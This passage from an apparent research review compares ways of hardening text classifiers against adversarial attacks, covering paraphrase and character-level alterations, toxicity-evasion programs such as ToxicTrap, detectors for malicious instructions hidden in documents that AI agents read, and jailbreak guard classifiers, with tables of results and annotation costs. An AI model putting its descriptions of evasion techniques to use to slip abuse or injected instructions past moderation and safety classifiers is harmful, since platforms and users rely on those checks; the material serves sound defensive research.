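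Adding paraphrases to the training data reduced the share of broken examples to 31.4% for film reviews and 19.8% for SICK. Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed. But Iyyer and colleagues point out that the attack used the same templates as the training, so the result shows robustness only to those structures. The classifier was an LSTM, a type of network that BERT and similar models soon replaced.

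*Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (Huang and Chang, 2021) introduced SynPG, a program that learns to paraphrase without sentence pairs. SynPG splits a sentence into its unordered words and a syntax tree without words, and learns to rebuild the sentence from the two. To paraphrase, it combines the same words with a different tree. During training it ignores 40% of the words at random, so it has to supply words that are not in the original. This makes the paraphrases more varied but not always better. Human raters judged 44% of them correct and grammatical, 32% correct but ungrammatical, and the rest not paraphrases.

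For three tasks, Huang and Chang added four SynPG paraphrases of each training example to the training data. They then attacked the classifiers with the older program of Iyyer and colleagues, using five paraphrases per test example. Because the training and attack paraphrases came from different generators, this test is somewhat stricter than the original one. The figures are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
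|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 91.9 | 88.9 | 46.7 | 39.6 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 84.1 | 80.1 | 52.8 | 35.5 |
| RTE (does one text entail another?) | 63.2 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 33.9 |

The rounds gave substantial protection on the two tasks that compare sentences and modest protection on film reviews. They also lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 2.5 to 4 points, a drop that did not appear in the earlier experiment.

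Neither experiment involved rounds of human attacks, so they show what paraphrases can add but not which weaknesses remain after the rounds. Creanga and Dinu's newer experiment, from 2026, does not settle the question either, because the RoBERTa classifier that resisted rewriting was heavily biased towards the machine-written label.

### Grammatical shortcuts

A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring a grammatical change that alters the meaning. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to detect this in NLI. It targets three shortcuts, in which a model assumes that a text entails any sentence made up of the same words, any unbroken run of its words, or any complete grammatical unit inside it. These assumptions usually give the right answer on MNLI, perhaps because crowdworkers asked to write an entailed sentence often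 saved effort by reusing words from the text.

For each shortcut, HANS contains pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. The only possible answers are "entails" and "does not entail", so random guessing is right 50% of the time. BERT trained on MNLI answered "entails" almost every time. On pairs with no entailment, it was right 28% of the time for the shared-words shortcut, 5% for unbroken runs and 13% for grammatical units.

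Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tried to correct this with a small number of examples. A program took sentences from MNLI, swapped the subject and object, and labelled the result as not entailed. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI's 297,000 training examples. The table shows BERT's accuracy, in per cent, on some types of pair in HANS before and after they added the largest set.

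| First text | Second text | Correct answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | Does not entail | 19 | 100 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | Does not entail | 33 | 83 |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | Does not entail | 12 | 23 |
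| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | Does not entail | 1 | 3 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | Does not entail | 1 | 13 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Entails | 100 | 67 |

Across all the pairs with shared words and no entailment, accuracy rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding 405 examples was enough to reach 71%. The improvement extended to structures absent from the added examples, such as the relative clause in the second row. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had already learned a good deal about sentence structure from general text, but that training on MNLI had done little to make it use this knowledge. Adding examples with randomly scrambled words brought no reliable gain, so the grammar of the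 added examples evidently mattered.

A few hundred examples can evidently help a lot when they draw on something the network has already learned. If RoBERTa had learned nothing comparable about broken-up words, this would fit with M3 gaining little from the misspellings in its training data. The comparison is loose, though, because the tasks and networks differ. Wallace and colleagues found no gain on HANS after 20 rounds with human attackers, whereas Min and colleagues achieved one with their program.

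The improvement was narrower than the rise from 28% to 73% suggests. On pairs with no entailment, accuracy reached only 23% for unbroken runs of words and 18% for grammatical units. Meanwhile, BERT's accuracy on real entailments with shared words fell from 96% to 77%. Accuracy over the whole of HANS rose only from 57% to 62%.

The last row of the table matters most for rephrasing attacks. "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors" mean the same, and an attacker could easily turn one into the other to disguise a sentence. Before the extra training, BERT always classified the first as entailing the second, though probably just because they share so many words. Afterwards it misclassified a third of such pairs. Training on examples where grammar changes the meaning had also made it treat some harmless rephrasings as real changes. A defence against rephrasing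 would therefore have to include both examples where the meaning changes and examples where it stays the same, and the two are hard to balance. Min and colleagues tried mixing exchanged subjects and objects with passive sentences, some labelled as entailed and some not. The medium-sized set kept accuracy on real entailments with shared words at 92%, but accuracy on the pairs with no entailment reached only 64%.

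## What happens when altered text is added to the training data?

Training on altered text helps most against the kinds of alteration in the training data. It helps less against other kinds and occasionally makes a classifier worse at handling them. It also sometimes lowers accuracy on ordinary text, by up to 11 points in one experiment.

Adding altered text to the training data is still the obvious way to fill the gap that hard-example rounds leave. Annotators rarely write zero-width characters, but a program can insert them into any number of texts. Nobody has to relabel those texts, because their meaning stays the same. Eger and Benz, and the later teams that retrained toxicity classifiers this way, started from classifiers that had not been through any hard-example rounds. Their results show what altered text contributes by itself, but not how well it combines with attacks written by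 people.

### From one review to a training set

Suppose researchers want to protect the restaurant review classifier against inserted punctuation. They first set the strength of the alteration, meaning how many words it affects and how many characters within each word. Altering about a quarter of the words might produce "The so.up was excellent and we wi.ll come back", which keeps the label "positive". The researchers mix such texts with unaltered reviews and retrain the classifier. They then test it on unaltered reviews, reviews with inserted punctuation, and reviews with an alteration absent from the training data, such as look-alike letters.

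They also have to decide how much weight the altered texts get. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, express this as a number α between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

α × (loss on altered texts) + (1 − α) × (loss on original texts),

where the loss measures how wrong the classifier's predictions are. With α = 0, this is ordinary training. As α rises, mistakes on altered text count for more and mistakes on original text for less, so a classifier that cannot get both right will give up some accuracy on ordinary text.

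Eger and Benz trained on text altered at three strengths, with 20%, 50% or 80% of the words changed. For inserted symbols, look-alike characters and typing errors, the same percentage was the chance of a change at each position within a word.

### Protection against the trained kind

The table shows RoBERTa's percentage accuracy on NLI when the program altered half of the words. RoBERTa scored 90.4% on unaltered text, and guessing would score about 33%.

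| Alteration in the test | No altered training text | Trained on all the other kinds | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 35.3 | 48.8 | not reported |
| Letters shuffled | 45.7 | 57.5 | 78.6 |
| Vowels removed | 51.6 | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| Inserted symbols | 52.3 | 74.9 | 82.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 60.2 | 70.7 | 83.0 |
| Common misspellings | 65.6 | 73.1 | 85.5 |
| Last letter cut off | 72.9 | 82.0 | 87.5 |
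| Words run together | 77.5 | 76.9 | 87.5 |
| Spelled by sound | 84.8 | 86.3 | 89.4 |

Training on the same kind of altered text that the attack uses recovered most of the lost performance in every case where Eger and Benz report it. RoBERTa can therefore learn to handle broken-up words, at least when its training data contains enough of them. But Eger and Benz call this result an unrealistic upper bound, because the defender would have to know how the attacker was going to alter the text.

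Look-alike characters seem harder to learn than inserted symbols. RoBERTa's accuracy at labelling each word's part of speech was 48.1% with look-alikes and 46.9% with symbols. Training on text altered the same way raised it to 66.6% with look-alikes and 88.4% with symbols.

The number of possible variants may explain the difference. The program used only one symbol per word, out of about 30, so a ten-letter word has roughly 15,000 versions with inserted symbols. With 20 look-alikes for each letter, the same word has about 17 trillion versions. This somewhat supports the conjecture that rounds of hard examples fail partly because there are too many variants to train on. But inserted symbols leave every original letter in place, which may instead be why they are easier to learn.

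Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested a more targeted attack. They used a large set of labelled comments to list 50,000 words associated with toxicity, and altered only those words. Their program scrambled a word's inner letters, replaced some letters with look-alikes, or replaced the whole word with a similarly spelled one. It also diluted the toxic part by repeating harmless phrases from the text at the end. Ten people rated the toxicity of original and altered comments, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two. The alterations evidently left the insults readable, unlike the heaviest ones in other experiments.

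On Wikipedia comments, the attack lowered BERT's recall from 91% to 60%, and training on similarly altered text raised it to 77%. On offensive tweets, recall fell from 72% to 34% and recovered only to 45%. The training set had 159,000 Wikipedia comments but only 13,000 tweets, which may be why recall recovered less on tweets.

Part of the recovery on Wikipedia comments came with more false alarms. F1 on altered text rose only from 0.596 to 0.614, which means that precision fell from about 59% to 51%. The classifier also became better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Its AUC, which does not depend on how readily it flags a text, fell from 0.974 to 0.901 under attack and rose to 0.940 after the training. The training recovered about half of the loss in both AUC and recall.

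In a third experiment, described in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) built a program called ToxicTrap to attack classifiers. It ranks the words of a toxic text by their influence on the classifier, then changes them one at a time, by altering characters or substituting near-synonyms, until the classifier calls the text harmless. Bespalov and colleagues trained classifiers on the altered texts, then ran ToxicTrap again on the retrained classifiers. The F1 scores in the table are for unaltered text.

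| Classifier | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 99 | 60 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Wikipedia comments, several kinds of toxicity | 99 | 72 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Tweets, hateful, offensive or neither | 72 | 11 | 0.730 | 0.738 |
| The same tweets, trained on five other attacks | 72 | 6 | 0.730 | 0.685 |

The drop to 11% on tweets may overstate the improvement, because ToxicTrap alters only toxic texts, both for training and for the test. A classifier can lower the attack's success rate by treating strange spelling as toxic, and neither score in the table would show this. The F1 scores do include harmless tweets, but only unaltered ones. About 83% of the tweets in the training data were already hateful or offensive, which would make the classifier even more likely to learn this shortcut. M4 apparently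 learned a similar one from the hate speech rounds. Training on altered harmless texts as well would make the classifier less likely to rely on strange spelling.

Because the altered text mixes synonyms with changed characters, it is also impossible to tell how much of the improvement concerns characters. Some of the substitutions replaced a swear word with a mild one such as "lousy", so the new text may no longer have been offensive, in which case the classifier was right to call it harmless.

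### Does the protection carry over?

An attacker can switch to another alteration as soon as one stops working, so protection that transfers to other kinds of alteration matters more in practice than protection against the kind used in training. Eger and Benz measured transfer by training on one kind of alteration and testing on another, and by training on all kinds except the one in the test. The figures are average gains on altered text, in percentage points of the score on unaltered text.

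| Training data | Parts of speech | NLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| All other kinds | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One other kind | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Training on a broad mixture of alterations transfers better than training on a single one. On NLI, the mixture gave about half the gain of training on the right kind of alteration. The even better result for toxic comments probably overstates the transfer, because RoBERTa's AUC on unaltered comments also rose, from 0.93 to between 0.96 and 0.98. The first classifier may have had too little training. A general improvement of that size could account for roughly half of the 7 points in the last row.

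Training on one kind of alteration helps a model handle similar kinds. In the part-of-speech task, Eger and Benz found that inserted symbols, look-alikes, keyboard errors, common misspellings, missing vowels and missing last letters formed one group. The two ways of shuffling letters formed a second, and spelling by sound belonged to neither. Training on keyboard errors raised accuracy on inserted symbols, which are in the same group, from 46.9% to 59.3%, while training on shuffled letters lowered it to 39.1%.

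Even training on the broad mixture can lower accuracy. When the program ran words together at the highest strength, RoBERTa's accuracy on NLI was 69.1% without altered training text and 62.8% after training on all the other kinds. Perhaps the other alterations taught the network to read fragments in ways that make it harder to find two intact words in a merged one, though Eger and Benz did not test this. Look-alike characters show the limits of transfer more clearly, because at medium strength the mixture raised accuracy on them by 13 points but still left it below 50%.

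Kurita and colleagues expected poor transfer for two reasons. First, attackers can easily change which words they disguise, so a defender who trains on one list may face another. Second, the same operation, such as swapping two letters, can change the input fragments of one word quite differently from those of another, so there may be no regular pattern for the network to learn. The second reason fits how the tokeniser splits altered words. However, they did not test a changed list, since they used the same one to alter the training and test texts.

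They instead trained a network to recognise disguised words in general before teaching it anything about toxicity. This network, a denoising autoencoder, receives text in which a program has altered 70% of the words, and learns to predict the original words. It reads each word letter by letter and also uses the surrounding words, because spelling alone is sometimes not enough. "Duck" is a bird in "the duck is swimming", but elsewhere it may be a disguised swear word. The toxicity classifier then works from the network's internal representation of the text.

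The developers still have to know which kinds of alteration to expect, but they no longer need to know which words the attacker will disguise. This requirement is easier to meet because only a limited number of kinds of alteration leave a word readable. The table shows recall on the combined attack, in per cent. "Trained" means the toxicity classifier was also trained on altered text.

| Classifier | Wikipedia, untrained | Wikipedia, trained | Tweets, untrained | Tweets, trained |
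|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.4 | 76.5 | 34.2 | 44.6 |
| Denoising network | 59.7 | 73.3 | 38.8 | 59.6 |
| Average of both | 72.5 | 79.9 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Against altered characters alone, the denoising network caught 64% of toxic Wikipedia comments, only slightly more than BERT's 61%, even though it had been trained on exactly these alterations. Adding harmless phrases lowered its recall more than BERT's. Averaging the two classifiers' scores gave the highest recall in every column, presumably because they miss different texts. The tweet test contains only 860 tweets, so its smaller differences are uncertain.

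In the experiment in the table's last row, Bespalov and colleagues trained a classifier on five attacks other than ToxicTrap, and ToxicTrap then succeeded only 6% of the time. But those five attacks already included the kinds of alteration that ToxicTrap combines: inserted, deleted and swapped characters, look-alikes, and synonyms from the same kind of word list. The experiment therefore shows protection against a new combination of familiar alterations, but provides little evidence about a new kind of alteration. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that shared patterns may explain the result.

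*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) provides a sharper test with newer models. It studies models that score texts instead of labeling them. Retrievers and rerankers score passages for a search query, and reward models score a chatbot's answers while developers train it. Attackers try to push a bad text's score above a good one's.

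One form of training used simple edits that insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words. Another used inserted sentences. A third combined both with two other methods, one that swaps pieces of text and one that alters the network's internal numbers. The table shows each attack's success rate against a reward model, in per cent. The figures in brackets are the average number of steps the attack took, counting a failed attack as 512.

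| Attack | No such training | Simple edits | Inserted sentences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93.3 (98) | 67.0 (256) | 85.0 (163) | 62.7 (276) |
| Swaps chosen with access to the network | 95.3 (94) | 88.0 (176) | 92.0 (142) | 64.7 (272) |
| Swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3 (49) | 96.0 (71) | 97.7 (74) | 97.0 (83) |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33 | 1.79 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

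Training on simple edits more than doubled the work needed to attack the network with such edits, and nearly doubled it for swaps chosen with access to the network. It helped less against swaps proposed by a language model. The protection therefore carried over to other small edits, but was weaker against them.

Protection from training on simple edits did not carry over reliably to inserted text. In rerankers, inserted sentences succeeded 21.1% of the time before this training and 23.0% afterwards. Training on inserted sentences cut their success rate to 0.2%, but simple edits then succeeded slightly more often (96.2% instead of 94.2%) and in fewer steps. Combining the methods kept the success rate of inserted sentences at 0.3% and made simple edits much harder. These results agree with Eger and Benz's finding that a broad mixture is the safest choice when the next attack is unknown. They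 also show that a mixture of only small edits leaves out other attacks that are just as easy to carry out.

The training may still have helped, despite the attack's high success rates. The attack tried 256 versions of a text at each step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 versions in all. Few people posting on a website could make that many attempts. Tamber and colleagues allowed so many because testing with fewer can make a model look more robust than it is.

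### What happens to accuracy on ordinary text?

Training on altered text reduced performance on unaltered text in some experiments but not in others. In Eger and Benz's study, RoBERTa lost one to two points on unaltered NLI texts after training on broad mixtures. In Kurita and colleagues' study, BERT's F1 on unaltered Wikipedia comments fell from 0.685 to 0.653, and they suspect that the model had adapted too closely to the altered text. Bespalov and colleagues' classifiers lost no performance on unaltered text after training on ToxicTrap, but training on the five other attacks instead lowered F1 on tweets from 0.730 to 0.685.

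Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, found both extremes in one study. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw, a set of comments people wrote on Wikipedia, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups. They then added one attacked text to the training data for every three clean ones. The attack replaced words, for example "observations" with "terms", but did not alter spelling, so the results are more relevant to the general drawbacks of this training than to protection against altered characters. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

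| Classifier and dataset | Clean text before | Clean text after | Attacked text before | Attacked text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 | 82.9 | 0.2 | 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 | 86.5 | 0.0 | 58.9 |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 | 88.7 | 0.0 | 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 | 83.6 | 0.0 | 59.1 |

On ToxiGen, the training greatly improved performance on attacked text without reducing accuracy on clean text. On Jigsaw, it lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. Only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would be right 92.1% of the time. Both retrained classifiers did worse than that. Even if the retrained RoBERTa missed every toxic comment, it must have wrongly flagged at least 9% of the harmless ones, up from at most 6% before the training.

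Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to how each classifier reaches its decision. Switching off a single attention head, a small component that combines information from different words, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on a balanced Jigsaw test by almost 12 points. No head had nearly as large an effect on ToxiGen. They argue that training on attacked text disturbs a decision that depends on one component but leaves intact a decision that is spread across many.

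This is plausible, but two datasets cannot establish it, and Jigsaw and ToxiGen differ in other ways. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments chosen for attack were toxic, compared with about half of the ToxiGen texts. The attack succeeded against BERT on 5,026 of the Jigsaw comments, so at least 88% of those were harmless comments altered to look toxic. Training on such an unbalanced set could disrupt a classifier for reasons unrelated to attention heads. The gain on Jigsaw is also weak evidence that retraining helps catch disguised abuse.

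Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried training that slightly changes the numbers representing each word instead of changing the text. This kept accuracy on clean text at or above its original level on both datasets and raised accuracy on attacked text to between 35% and 69%. On Jigsaw, however, RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked text fell from 69% after one pass through the training data to 12% after the second. Its accuracy on clean text dropped by only about one and a half points, so a developer who tracked only that measure would hardly have noticed the change.

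Tamber and colleagues largely avoided a drop in performance on ordinary tasks. After combined training, the average rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for reward models. This may be because, for most types of alteration, they penalised the model only if it scored the altered text higher than the original, which leaves it free to score the original as before. A toxicity classifier could be trained with the reverse rule, which would penalise it whenever it rated an altered hateful text as less hateful than the original. Tamber and colleagues did not try this on classifiers, so it is uncertain whether it would have prevented the losses on Jigsaw.

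### Attackers who respond to the training

A set of attacked texts can stop being a good test as soon as the classifier changes. Furniturewala and Zubiaga apparently tested their retrained classifiers on texts that had fooled the original ones. This explains the scores near zero before retraining, and it makes the later scores optimistic, because a new search might find texts that fool the retrained classifier. Bespalov and colleagues did run a new search after retraining, and ToxicTrap still succeeded on 60% or more of the toxic Wikipedia comments. The two attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but testing with a new search is closer to what a moderator faces.

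Liu and colleagues compared both situations for a different kind of text classifier, one that detects malicious instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads, such as an instruction on a web page to send money to a stranger. It removes suspicious sentences before the agent receives the text. It classifies each sentence based on the sentence itself and how much it changes the combined meaning of the user's request and the document.

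A language model produced the altered training examples by paraphrasing the malicious sentences, with no attempt to fool the detector. Liu and colleagues then tested the detector on fixed attacks and on adaptive ones, which a program developed separately against each defence. Their detector outperformed earlier defences on security, the agent's task performance, or both. Training on paraphrases often improved security considerably but made the agent moderately less useful, and raising α shifted the balance towards security. The best balance varied between domains, so a setting that works for a banking assistant may not suit a travel assistant.

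Here, fairly simple training examples helped against an attacker who adapts. The same was true for altered characters in the reward models of Tamber and colleagues. Each of their training examples contained a single edit, while the attack could make hundreds, each chosen by its effect on the score. Developers can therefore gain something from the training without reproducing the strongest attack. Liu and colleagues advise against training on attacks from the adaptive test, because the detector would probably adjust to those attacks and fail on others.

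### Do larger models need fewer altered examples?

A larger model has usually learned from more general text, including more misspellings and disguised words, so it might need fewer altered examples for the same protection. None of these experiments can confirm this. Tamber and colleagues compared the robustness of models ranging from BERT, with about 110 million parameters, to a Llama model with 3 billion, but each size had a different task. The larger models took more steps to attack even before the training, which could be due to their size, their task or how the researchers defined success.

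Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attacked Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. At most 15% of the texts that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa fooled it too. Attacks aimed directly at Llama Guard 2 succeeded 80.5% of the time on ToxiGen, compared with 69.1% for BERT and 60.8% for RoBERTa. Its size evidently did not protect it from these direct attacks, although the comparison is uneven because only the two smaller models had trained on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not retrain Llama Guard 2 on attacked text, so their results don't show how many altered examples it would need. Researchers could find out by training several sizes of the same model on the same task and measuring how recall on altered text rises with the number of altered examples.

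## What does another round cost when a new attack appears?

If people write and check every entry, another round of 10,000 hard examples costs roughly £12,000 in wages (estimated below) and probably takes several weeks. Smaller rounds can take a day. A language model can now write much of the data from a description of the attack and a few dozen examples. For character-level attacks, a simple program can produce labelled examples almost for free. The developer must still retrain, test and redeploy the classifier.

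According to Bitton and colleagues, when a new attack is discovered, the developer has to gather and label examples or generate them, retrain the model, and redeploy it. They warn that this can take a long time, especially with a large model or an attack that is hard to reproduce. Their list should also include checking the labels and running regression tests, which show whether the new model still does well what the old one did well. Once deployed, the retrained model is as fast as the old one, so the defence adds no running costs.

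### What human writing has cost

Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage. Ten people worked for twelve weeks, and another ten joined for the last four. Their hours varied, and the paper gives no total. If everyone had worked 35 hours a week, they would have worked 5,600 hours and earned about £90,000, or £2.20 for each of the 41,255 entries. The actual amount was probably lower. This estimate includes paid training and meetings, but not the time of the two supervising experts or the researchers.

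The experts reviewed 1,011 entries in round 1, then 760, 981 and 967 in the later rounds. Each annotator attended an onboarding session, half a day of training, at least one individual session and a daily meeting. A company that has no such team when a new attack appears would have to recruit and train one first. Vidgen and colleagues kept their team small partly because they had to look after the welfare of annotators who spent their working days reading and writing hate speech.

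Wallace and colleagues worked much faster with crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who only had to pass a short test. They collected 550 sentences under each of their three conditions in about 24 hours, including the label checks. Sentences written against a model cost about twice as much as ordinary ones because workers took longer to write and verify them. Of the 11,000 sentences written against the continually updated model, 37% failed the checks, compared with 30% of those written without a model.

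Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial sentences better value, because accuracy with ordinary data levelled off and buying more of it would have achieved little. That conclusion is reasonable for a project that can run 20 rounds, but less reassuring for a developer in a hurry, because ordinary data gave the better model during the first four rounds and cost half as much. Their test covered inference in general, though, and a few hundred examples of one specific attack may well improve a model's accuracy against that attack sooner.

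### A round of 10,000 entries

Suppose an annotator takes three minutes to write an entry, three colleagues each spend half a minute checking it, and everyone earns £16 an hour. Vidgen et al. paid that wage, but the times are assumptions.

| Task | Calculation | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10,000 × 3 minutes | 500 | £8,000 |
| Checking | 10,000 × 3 × 0.5 minutes | 250 | £4,000 |
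| Total | | 750 | £12,000 |

Each entry costs £1.20, below the £2.20 ceiling for the real project. The total depends mostly on writing time, and rises to £20,000 if each entry takes six minutes. Expert review is extra, and would take another 83 hours for 1,000 disputed entries at five minutes each.

Errors also become more expensive to find as the classifier improves. M1 misclassified 54.7% of the entries in its round, and at that rate £12,000 buys 5,470 misclassified entries at £2.19 each. At M4's rate of 27.7%, it buys 2,770 at £4.33 each. These figures somewhat exaggerate the loss of value, because correctly classified entries are useful too. In the trial by Kaushik and colleagues, a random selection of adversarial questions made better training data than only the questions that fooled the model.

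Ten annotators working full time could finish the 750 hours in just over two weeks. Vidgen and colleagues ran their four rounds from 21 September 2020 to 14 January 2021, about four weeks per round. Annotators worked flexible hours, and between rounds the team had to settle disputed labels, revise the guidelines and train the next model. More money would shorten only some of this process.

### A further round for emoji

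After England lost the Euro 2020 football final, people posted large numbers of racist messages containing emoji. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) describe three further rounds of adversarial retraining aimed only at this style of abuse. They started with a DeBERTa classifier already trained on data from all four earlier text rounds. It did well on hate expressed in words, but its training data contained few emoji.

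An emoji can express the hateful part of a message. "My new manager is a woman" is neutral until the writer adds a disgusted face, and a weapon emoji can replace the verb in a threat. These are semantic attacks because the reader has to understand what the emoji means in the sentence. Replacing a letter in a slur with an emoji is closer to a character-level attack.

The team first searched Twitter for two weeks and sorted a sample of 3,295 tweets into types to find out what people were doing. They then wrote a test suite of 3,930 short statements. Three annotators labelled every statement, and the researchers replaced 119 that were ambiguous or unrealistic.

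Each of the three rounds then took a week. Ten trained annotators wrote entries to fool the current model, and two other people checked each one. The annotators also made a small edit to each entry to reverse its label, changing either the emoji or a few words, and two people checked each edit. The rounds produced 5,912 entries, half of them edits. At the times and wages assumed above, writing and checking them would take about 394 hours and cost £6,300, excluding the preparatory work.

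At the end of each week, Kirk and colleagues retrained on all the data so far. They tried repeating the new entries 1, 5, 10 or 100 times, and compared DeBERTa with BERTweet, which was trained on tweets. The next target model had to do well on both the newest emoji entries and the older entries without emoji. The older entries served as a regression test, since retraining on emoji could have made the classifier worse on material from the previous four rounds.

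Kirk and colleagues report that the final models detected emoji-based hate much better than existing commercial and academic models and still performed well on text alone. The same researchers designed both the test suite and the training rounds, which may make the result look better than it is, although different annotators worked on each. The result is still good evidence that a targeted round can work within weeks. It also shows how specific the protection from earlier rounds can be, since models trained on about 41,000 hard examples still handled emoji-based hate poorly.

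### Supporting the annotators

People write slowly and tend to run out of ideas. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, tried to address both problems while building GAHD, a dataset of German hate speech. Annotators wrote freely in the first round and received a different kind of support in each of the next three.

For round 2, the team machine-translated Vidgen and colleagues' English entries and kept those that the current German model got wrong. Annotators only had to accept or reject each translation, though they could also write new entries inspired by what they read. For round 3, the model classified a million sentences from German newspapers and flagged 8,056 as hateful. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so nearly all of these were likely false alarms. Annotators checked them, starting with those the model was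 most confident about, and produced 3,227 examples. In round 4, annotators received examples that were difficult for the model and edited them to reverse the label.

To compare the rounds fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 training examples from each round to the original training data and measured accuracy on the German version of HateCheck. Accuracy was 76.8% before any of these additions.

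| Source of examples | Examples collected | Share hateful | Change in accuracy from 800 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: free writing | 2,175 | 46% | +2.8 |
| Round 2: translations | 4,134 | 74% | +1.2 |
| Round 3: newspaper sentences | 3,227 | 1.5% | −2.1 |
| Round 4: edited examples | 1,460 | 39% | +1.3 |
| Mixture of all four | 10,996 | 42% | +9.8 |

The mixture did far better than any single source. This may be partly because the examples in rounds 2 and 3 mostly share one label, which pushes the model towards that label. But training on round 1, which is about as balanced as the mixture, gained only 2.8 points, so variety also seems to matter. Training on all 7,701 examples gained 12.2 points, only slightly more than training on 800 mixed ones. A team with little money might therefore do better to collect a few hundred examples in each of several ways than thousands in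 one way.

The labour was cheap. Seven annotators each worked 30 hours for a little over 30 Swiss francs an hour, so their wages came to about 6,300 francs, or less than 60 centimes per example. The full cost was higher, because two more people joined for round 4 and the researchers did the expert reviews themselves. The main saving came from rounds 2 and 3, in which annotators mostly judged existing sentences. Collection still took two to four weeks per round, and the four rounds were spread over four months, as in the English project.

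In *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection*, their final report on the project, Schneider and Goldzycher (2024) concede that checked examples help less than handwritten ones but argue that their lower price can make up for this. The argument is plausible, but they support it with the model's progress over the four rounds rather than the hours spent on each kind of example, so nobody can yet calculate the gain per franc.

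Translation is a workable shortcut only if somebody has already collected attacks in another language. Newspapers supply false alarms but almost no disguised abuse. When a new attack appears, neither source is likely to contain it, so people must find or write the first examples before editing can produce more.

### Attack data from language models

The classifiers that guard chat systems face the same problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make the system produce something it should refuse. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) points out that fixes lag behind because developers can collect examples only after a new method is discovered. Several recent projects use a language model to speed up the next step, expanding the first examples into a full training set.

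*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) generates training data from a "constitution", a written list of rules about what is harmful and what is not. A language model without the usual refusal training writes requests that cover the categories in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model filters out any refusals, and a program varies the remaining texts. When a new kind of harm appears, developers can change the rules and regenerate the data instead of briefing a team of annotators.

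*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard classifier in production that needs a description of each new attack and at least 30 examples. At the rates in the worked example, people could write and check 30 examples in a little over two hours. If the attack uses a new technique, a program then applies it to existing texts, which keep their labels. Most of the harmless training texts are ordinary safe requests disguised the same way, so the classifier learns that the disguise alone doesn't indicate harm. The hate speech rounds lacked this safeguard for misspellings, which may explain M4's apparent false alarms on look-alike keyboard characters.

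*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) also makes heavy use of harmless counterparts. It uses 74 openly available models to write pairs of similar texts, one risky and one harmless, which should make the data more varied than one model's output. A final stage verifies the texts.

A targeted set can be small. The Polish safety classifier in *Baszta* (2026) was trained mostly on statements, whereas jailbreaks are usually commands such as "Devise a strategy". The developers had a language model write 340 prompts about crime and 200 about self-harm in that style. People could have written and checked the same 540 prompts in about 40 hours, for roughly £650 at the rates above. For a set this small, using a language model therefore mainly saves time. It saves a lot of money only when a developer needs tens of thousands of examples or has to repeat the exercise every few weeks.

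Generated labels still need checking. When a program transforms a labeled text, the old label usually remains correct. When a language model writes a new text, the label is only what the developer asked for, and the model may have written something else. Training can succeed despite wrong labels, as it did with DI, the simpler imitation program of Sinha and colleagues, but a developer who skips the checks risks a worse classifier.

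### Costs that remain when the examples are free

Character-level attacks are the easiest to produce new training examples for. Applying the nine alterations of Bitton and colleagues once to each of the 41,255 hate speech entries would quickly produce 371,295 altered texts on an ordinary computer. Each text would keep its original label, and a person could check a small sample to confirm that the texts were still readable. This would remove almost all of the £12,000 cost of writing and checking.

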